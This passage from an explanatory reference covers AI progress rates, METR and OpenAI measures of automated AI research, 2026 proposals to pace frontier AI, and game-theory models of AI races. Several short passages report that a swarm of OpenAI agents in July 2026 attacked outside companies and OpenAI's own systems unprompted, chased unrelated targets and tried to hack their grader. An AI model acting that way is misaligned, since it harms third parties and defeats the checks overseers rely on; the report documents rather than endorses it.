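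These shortages may have slowed AI more than all the letters did, because developers would have bought more compute if they could. But buyers worked hard to get around the shortages. Musk's company brought gas turbines to Memphis to power a new data centre, which it set up in about four months. High prices also gave suppliers a reason to expand, so growth was still very fast.

Regulators mostly delayed products. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in the spring of 2023, and Google's chatbot Bard reached the European Union almost four months after the United States. In China, Baidu announced its chatbot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the public until the end of August, after the government had introduced an approval process. Aguirre told Axios that this process proved governments could slow the release of AI if they wanted to. He was right, but a company can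 keep training its next model while it waits for approval.

### The pace itself

Here are the best scores on Epoch AI's index near the time of five of these events and six months after each. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Event | Best model at the time | Score | Best score six months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 125.8 |
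| Anthropic's scaling policy, September 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 126.6 |
| Tighter chip controls, October 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 127.3 |
| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.4 | 142.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and the end of Biden's order, January 2025 | o1 | 142.3 | 148.8 |

The best score didn't rise in the six months after the letter, although nobody had paused. GPT-4 was so far ahead that other developers needed about a year to pass it. If developers had agreed to pause, people would probably have credited the agreement for the lack of improvement. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the typical leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*.

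Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Progress on a second measure also sped up. The research group METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length rises from about 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It doubled every 131 days (roughly sevenfold a year) counting from 2023, and every 89 days (roughly seventeenfold a year) counting from 2024.

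The most likely cause of the speed-up is the new method behind reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures. The data best fit a separate trend for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change in pace. The other three measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers during training, so other abilities may not have improved as quickly.

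Neither measure shows any effect from the letters, promises or vetoes. A small effect could have gone undetected, since a month's delay in 2023 would have lowered the index by less than one point, and GPT-4's score could be off by several. But a restraint that halved the speed of progress for a year or two would be hard to miss, and the largest change in pace was an increase.

Reasoning models also show a weakness in the original request. If governments had enforced the pause by capping training compute at GPT-4's level until 2025, the cap would still have allowed DeepSeek's R1, whose May 2025 version used about a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scored 16 points higher. But DeepSeek might not have known what to try if OpenAI hadn't built a reasoning model first.

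## 2026: AI speeds its own development, and developers ask for a slower pace

People came up with the training method behind the speed-up of 2024, but by 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of the work that leads to such methods. Customers, generals and patients give researchers reasons to hurry. Automated AI research can speed up progress even if demand doesn't grow, because each advance can make the next one quicker.

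### The feedback loop

AI researchers think of a change, write code to test it, run the experiment, study the results and build the best ideas into the next model. If today's model does some of this faster than people, the next model arrives sooner and can take over more of the work. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train their own successors.

Faster research doesn't have to keep getting faster, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Suppose that each step of progress doubles the output of research and that the first step takes 12 months. The length of later steps then depends on how much more work each one takes than the last:

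| Work needed, compared with the previous step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 41 | 61 |

In the middle row, AI does more and more of the research, but progress never speeds up. A developer's report that AI writes most of its code is therefore weak evidence that progress is accelerating. In the top row, a government that needs a year to agree on a rule can have it ready by the end of step one if it starts when that step does. If it starts at step three, the industry will finish step four before the rule is ready.

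### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending in late October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

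The published estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

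METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though it thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. It also found that AI working without human help could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

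Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised such redactions. One reason to take the result seriously is that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

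### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

Suppose hardware and methods each contributed half of the old growth in effective compute. If total growth doubles while hardware's contribution stays the same, methods have to improve three times as fast. If methods contributed two-thirds of the old growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for the uncertainty in METR's figures.

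If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, improving methods three times as fast with the same compute takes nine times the labour, because the square root of nine is three. That gives a range of four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times because the faster pace has already used up some easy ideas. Anthropic's employees informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

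She means that a researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is more useful than having nine new colleagues who all need instructions. She writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The calculation depends on how much compute the researchers had. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown more than fourfold a year since 2023, and Tadepalli thinks research compute explains much of the company's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments need compute too. If the researchers had more compute for experiments, they could have doubled the pace with a much smaller boost from AI.

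In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance had sped up progress on top of reasoning training, one might expect some developer's pace to have doubled twice. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. Epoch AI's index fits this account fairly well, because the industry's best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

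METR may have seen evidence against this explanation, but the public can't tell whether it has. The two explanations predict different trends. A delayed benefit from reasoning training should leave Anthropic improving at a steady new rate, while a feedback loop should increase that rate further.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in its amended prospectus of 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from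 future models.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports how much work the company's agents do. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. Before June, they worked fewer total hours than OpenAI's researchers. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, and the median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October, that figure was $2,400, according to the follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

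EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Doubling an agent's success rate can far more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes, and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch. Handing the task over saves an average of 21 minutes if the agent succeeds 23 percent of the time, and 63 minutes if it succeeds 46 percent of the time.

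These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. In OpenAI's September figures, an AI classifier judged both the outcomes and the difficulty of the tasks. Success varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. High-level planning was still a tiny part of agents' output. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck, so the pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as these figures.

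OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. That would help only if safety research sped up enough. In the invented example from the first part of this reference, safety reached 18 points by the time capability reached 30. If AI doubled the speed of capability research but made safety research only 50% faster, safety would reach 13.5 by the same point. An uneven speedup like this seems a real possibility, because AI does best where a computer can check the answer, and it's often hard to check whether a model is safe.

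### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* as saying that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that shared safety measures were more urgent.

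The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast.

In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. By this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then used two years of accumulated ideas and spare compute at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from that time as the combined result of two years of research.

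A rough calculation suggests that catching up could explain the figures so far. If loss didn't fall at all during the two bad years, it must have fallen by nearly 0.06 a year in the rest of the period before 2026. Missing two years at that rate would leave a backlog of about 0.11, which the new rate would clear in around nine months. The backlog would then have run out in late 2026, so if loss keeps falling this fast through 2027, catching up won't be enough to explain it.

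Broader capability indexes don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a machine-written Swedish report, METR researchers offered the hypothesis in December that models differ in how well they use a long stretch of output to work on a problem. If so, a model could become much better at predicting text without doing much better on tests.

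### Slower growth in chips

The hardware supply grew more slowly over the same period. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but has since grown only about 2.5-fold a year. If progress depended on hardware alone, it should have slowed too.

Kaplan writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in 2025.

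A cap on the size of training runs would therefore probably slow AI less than it would have a few years ago. The supply of chips could still limit progress, because the agents and their experiments run on them. Worldwide sales are also a poor guide to any one developer's spending, and Anthropic's grew much faster than the market.

### From an option to pause to a slower pace

Anthropic moved first. On 4 June 2026 it published *When AI Builds Itself*, by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. Claude was by then writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). (That doesn't mean eight times as much research. If coding is half of the job, a simple formula like Cotra's turns it into about 2.8 times.)

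Clark and Favaro wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. Quartz (2026) describes a coordinated mechanism through which developers and governments could do this. Clark and Favaro didn't ask anyone to stop immediately. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, says Anthropic wanted developers, itself included, to prepare for a slowdown in case models began building their successors.

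They thought a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded developers in several countries to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called this an extremely complex arms control process. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days earlier.

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to.

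*Pacing the Frontier* came out later that month. Its signatories asked for tools to pace automated AI research in particular, and didn't say that anyone should slow down yet. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, as well as Amodei and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the smaller developer Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing these tools without waiting for the government. Meta's Shengjia Zhao warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

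### Amodei's essay

In September, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was the July attack, in which agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over a large part of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

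The first of Amodei's three steps is to place outside evaluators inside each frontier developer, with much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

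In the second step, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The third step brings in authoritarian governments, if anyone can find a way to verify that they comply. The steps needn't happen strictly in this order.

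Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too weak to make a pause worthwhile. They couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers had little misbehaviour to study. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

But next year's models will presumably be even more informative, so the case for slowing down now also depends on Amodei's other claim, that dangerous systems may be only months away.

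His position also leaves the critics of 2023 with a reasonable complaint. They wanted governments to start early on developing ways to slow AI, and in the summer of 2026 the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking for them.

### Allies and opponents

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's call. In November, Amodei also called for a waiting period before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one, and OpenAI's leaders suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss.

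The opponents included David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia. Chinese state media had already dismissed the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Some advocates of open models, which anyone can download and run, also opposed it. Rules that rely on supervising a few companies don't work well for open models, because a developer can't take back a model that thousands of people have copied.

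Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". A costly rule can favour an industry's leaders even if it applies to everyone. If evaluators and safety reports cost a developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its annualized revenue, while a start-up with $100 million in sales would pay half of its revenue. A limit on speed could also lock in the existing ranking of companies, and Anthropic was at or near the top.

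Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported regulation even when it faced this accusation. That is evidence of the company's persistence but little evidence of its motive. The July letter is better evidence, because Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, both signed it even though they work for smaller rivals that a rule favouring the leaders would hurt. Anthropic also promised to admit evaluators before any other company had to.

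People can propose the same rule out of self-interest or sincere fear, so the details of the rule matter more than their motives. A rule that applied only to developers above a high spending threshold would exempt start-ups. A rule that limited how fast the leading developers could advance while others caught up would reduce Anthropic's lead.

### Washington

Trump's public position changed several times that autumn. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced a task force on superintelligence under his director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements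 needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

He had become more willing to talk about the risks, but he hadn't accepted a limit on speed. His condition about China would rule out most limits that applied only to American companies. The White House accord of 29 September left developers free to keep releasing stronger models, and they did so within weeks.

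### What the companies slowed

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of a slowdown. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Other research continued under stronger controls, and most of the computing used in that period by Astra, OpenAI's strongest type of model, went to testing the new safeguards.

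OpenAI's next restriction had much less effect on its research as a whole. On 7 August, the company confined work on Astra to more secure systems because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra fell by a further 59.2 percent, but the amount for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2 percent.

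OpenAI concludes that when new controls restrict one use of compute, the compute will shift to other uses. Some of those uses may have been less valuable, so research could have slowed by more than 2 percent. Still, a rule that restricts only the most dangerous model may leave a developer almost as busy as before.

Anthropic reportedly delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. If the company stopped all research for six weeks in a year but worked at twice its old speed the rest of the time, it would still make as much progress that year as it used to make in about 1.8 years. The reported delay was narrower, since researchers could still improve existing models by other means.

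Both companies kept releasing models. Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, within about two weeks of Amodei's essay. By 26 October, OpenAI was offering GPT-6 Astra and three other models, according to Willison (2026), so the August restrictions had kept Astra off the market for less than three months. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks on 18 November, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

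Developers had probably begun training many of these models before September, so the releases don't rule out that some slowed down afterwards. A delay to a pretraining run in the autumn would show up in the models released in 2027.

It is also unclear how much of the effort went into safety. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capability and safety research, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion.

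## When rivals would agree to slow down: models from 2013 to 2026

Hassabis said "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why it should be so hard, using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

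### Greed and distrust in a two-player race

Suppose two developers want a prize worth V. If both pause until the technology is safe, each gets half. If only one races, it takes the whole prize unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability q and in which each developer loses L. If both race, they are equally likely to win, and the probability of catastrophe is still q.

A mutual pause is stable if neither developer would gain by breaking it alone:

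V ÷ 2 ≥ (1 − q) × V − q × L

which is the same as

q ≥ V ÷ (2 × (V + L))

If a catastrophe is as bad as the prize is good (V = L = 100), the pause is stable once the chance of catastrophe reaches 25 percent. If L is 900, 5 percent is enough. This table gives one developer's average result when the chance is 10 percent:

| What the two developers do | L = 100 | L = 900 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | 50 | 50 |
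| It races, its rival pauses | 80 | 0 |
| It pauses, its rival races | −10 | −90 |
| Both race | 35 | −45 |

With the smaller loss, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing whatever the rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. With the larger loss, neither developer wants to break a pause, but racing is still the best response to a rival that races, since −45 is better than −90. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Two developers in this position might race even though neither is greedy, because neither trusts the other to stop.

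With L at 900 and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a developer should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 47 percent likely to pause. That threshold rises to about 82 percent if the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent, and falls to 21 percent if the chance is 20 percent.

The example assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer added a separate 10 percent chance of catastrophe, joining a race would yield −130.5 and staying out would yield −90, so both developers would pause whatever each expected the other to do.

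The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets the threshold twice as high, because two players who both pause get nothing instead of sharing the prize. Even so, a 10 percent chance of doom meets it if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also describe the race as a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, racing to build it would be extremely dangerous for the racers too.

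Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found the same two possibilities for countries that choose between normal and accelerated development. They also considered countries that choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Suppose accelerating is worth 10 points to a country when AGI arrives, after subtracting the danger. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each round, cooperation is stable when normal development earns about half a point more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, normal development has to earn 10 points more. An agreement may therefore be easier to keep while AGI seems far away. Current sales make it harder to keep, because customers move to whoever has the better model and accelerating therefore tends to earn more even before AGI arrives.

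### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70 percent chance of turning out well and otherwise causes a disaster.

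A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success, where e is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, which matters more to it the more it dislikes its rivals. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, and with n teams the chance of that is 1 in n. Balancing the two effects gives

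safety = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, so each is more careless. Here is the chance of disaster under their formulas when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
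| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. More teams can be safer, however, if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. Surprisingly, making everyone's capability public increases the risk, because a leader with a rival close behind has to cut its safety to stay ahead.

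The teams in this model can choose how careful to be, but they can't agree to stop. A disaster is also never worse for them than a hated rival's success, so the model leaves out the main reason a government might have for stopping.

### When states prefer a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) changed both assumptions. In its model, two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses C, which can be much larger than 1.

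Roussel and colleagues assume that a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. They chose this figure after reviewing surveys, including one of over 2,700 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on that scale. They assume that a state that pauses and wins causes no catastrophe. The pause in their model is only a delay for the sake of safety, since one of the two states still builds superintelligence in the end.

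In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing raises a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on σ. A larger σ makes the outcome depend more on luck and less on having a lead. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always wins.

Their formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Mutual pause is stable if C is at least | Mutual racing is stable if C is at most |
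| --- | --- | --- |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses even if its rival races. Between those thresholds, they are in a stag hunt, where each state prefers to do whatever it expects its rival to do. If racing carried a 5 percent risk instead of 15 percent, the threshold for a stable mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

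Unequal states can also end up with one pausing and the other racing. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader will pause whatever the other state does once C is above about 1.4. The weaker state keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. American opponents of a pause fear that China would keep racing in this way if the United States paused.

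Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and that this is becoming more plausible as polls, open letters and new government safety institutes show growing concern. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.) This concern suggests that C is rising in people's minds, but it doesn't show whether C has passed 1.6 for the leaders who would have to decide.

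### When firms could pace themselves

In September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* whether firms that care only about profit could slow down without a government. In their model, two firms can change their speed at any moment, while safety, which stands for research and preparedness, improves at a constant rate. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. When capability exceeds safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and a wider gap never makes it less likely.

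Pacing in this model means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. If safety improves at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, everything depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profit when both firms race instead of pacing. If the danger is below this cutoff, the firms would rather both race than both pace, so no agreement lasts. The upper cutoff is the extra growth in a firm's profit when it races instead of pacing against a rival that is racing. Between the cutoffs, each firm paces if it expects the other to and races if it doesn't, so mutual pacing and mutual racing are both stable. Above the upper cutoff, mutual pacing remains stable but permanent racing doesn't,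 because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slowed.

Fudenberg and Koh didn't estimate these quantities for real companies. In one of their illustrations, safety improves at half the firms' top speed, and a firm with a small lead has to decide whether to let its rival catch up. Racing earns the firm 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit rate. Slowing down earns 0.3396 if the rival keeps racing afterwards, but their formulas give 0.370 if the rival then slows down too. Slowing down therefore earns 1.5 percent less than racing in the first case and 7 percent more in the second, so the firm races if it is sure that its rival will.

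Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less by waiting for safety when it moves almost as fast as they do. If α is 2 and β is 1, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers one cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other from 1 to 0.2.

Rival firms would therefore agree to slow down if disaster is likely enough and they trust each other. They also need to see each other's progress. If new models stay hidden inside a company for some time, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, the slowdown lasts only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it, which supports the first step of Amodei's plan.

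### How much faster rivals go than under a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (November 2026) tried to estimate the effect of rivalry. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5 percent of its compute to safety research and chooses how much to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake.

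Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months. Under a common rule, set to maximise the labs' joint value, it takes 69 months:

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
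| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Rivals go so much faster because they require a larger safety benefit before they accept a delay. Under the common rule, the labs accept one more month for safety research if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting their money later. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points. This includes the same 0.25 points, plus 0.5 because the lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership, in which a one-year lead over two rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent.

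One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that covers every lab. If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Requiring all labs to spend more on safety helps, but they race harder in response. The White House accord sets no limit on speed and leaves the labs' reasons for racing in place.

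The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then set the commercial contest to be strong enough that they would choose to. The model can therefore be used to estimate how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this fast, but not to predict how fast they will race. When Gan lowered the danger of racing to 25 percent, a common rule still cut it to 3.8 percent, but the contest explained less of the difference. If the danger were below about 11.8 percent, no contest, however strong, would make labs behave as assumed.

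The 69-month figure also depends on compute doubling every six months throughout. By the end, 0.06 percent of a lab's compute would exceed all the compute it had at the start. The rule serves the labs' joint interests and leaves out patients waiting for cures and people outside the industry whom a catastrophe would kill, so it isn't an estimate of the best speed for society.

### Why the models disagree

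| Model | Players | How bad a catastrophe can be | Can players react to each other? | Source of the numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | No worse than a hated rival's success | No | None |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Much worse than losing | No | Surveys, for the danger of racing |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Ends all profits | Yes, at once or after a delay | Illustrations only |
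| Gan | Two to five labs | Destroys everything the labs have at stake | No, each fixes its research share | A forecasters' scenario |

A bigger advantage for the winner makes racing more attractive in three of the four models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity represents this advantage. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of what the labs have at stake lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the danger above the safety level is constant, pacing becomes easier to sustain when a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's profits, because racing together is then less profitable and a firm that cheats gains no lead if its rival responds at once. So a large prize for the winner is mainly an obstacle to agreement when a developer can get well ahead before anyone notices. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against Racing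 to AGI* that supporters of racing overestimate this prize.

Rivals are more likely to hold back when they are unsure who will win. Gan uses nearly the same formula as Roussel and colleagues for how a lead affects the chance of winning. In Gan's model, the danger falls to 49 percent when a lead is half as decisive and rises to 81 percent when it is twice as decisive. People who say that a few months' lead will decide everything therefore make a race more likely if others believe them.

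States and firms have reason to hold back because a catastrophe would hurt them too. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a game between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage, and finds that cooperation becomes possible once shared dangers build up. But a shared danger is easier to ignore, and the labs in Gan's model ignore two-thirds of theirs. Firms can lose no more than they are worth, however many people die. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they counted some of society's losses as their own.

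The models seem to conflict most over information, which is harmful in the 2013 model but helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's. Teams in the 2013 model learn how close their rivals are but can't respond if one cuts its safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, teams can respond if a rival speeds up, which deters it from doing so. Ideally, then, an agreement would let each side see whether the others were keeping to the limit without showing exactly how far ahead or behind they were, though in practice an inspector's report might reveal that too.

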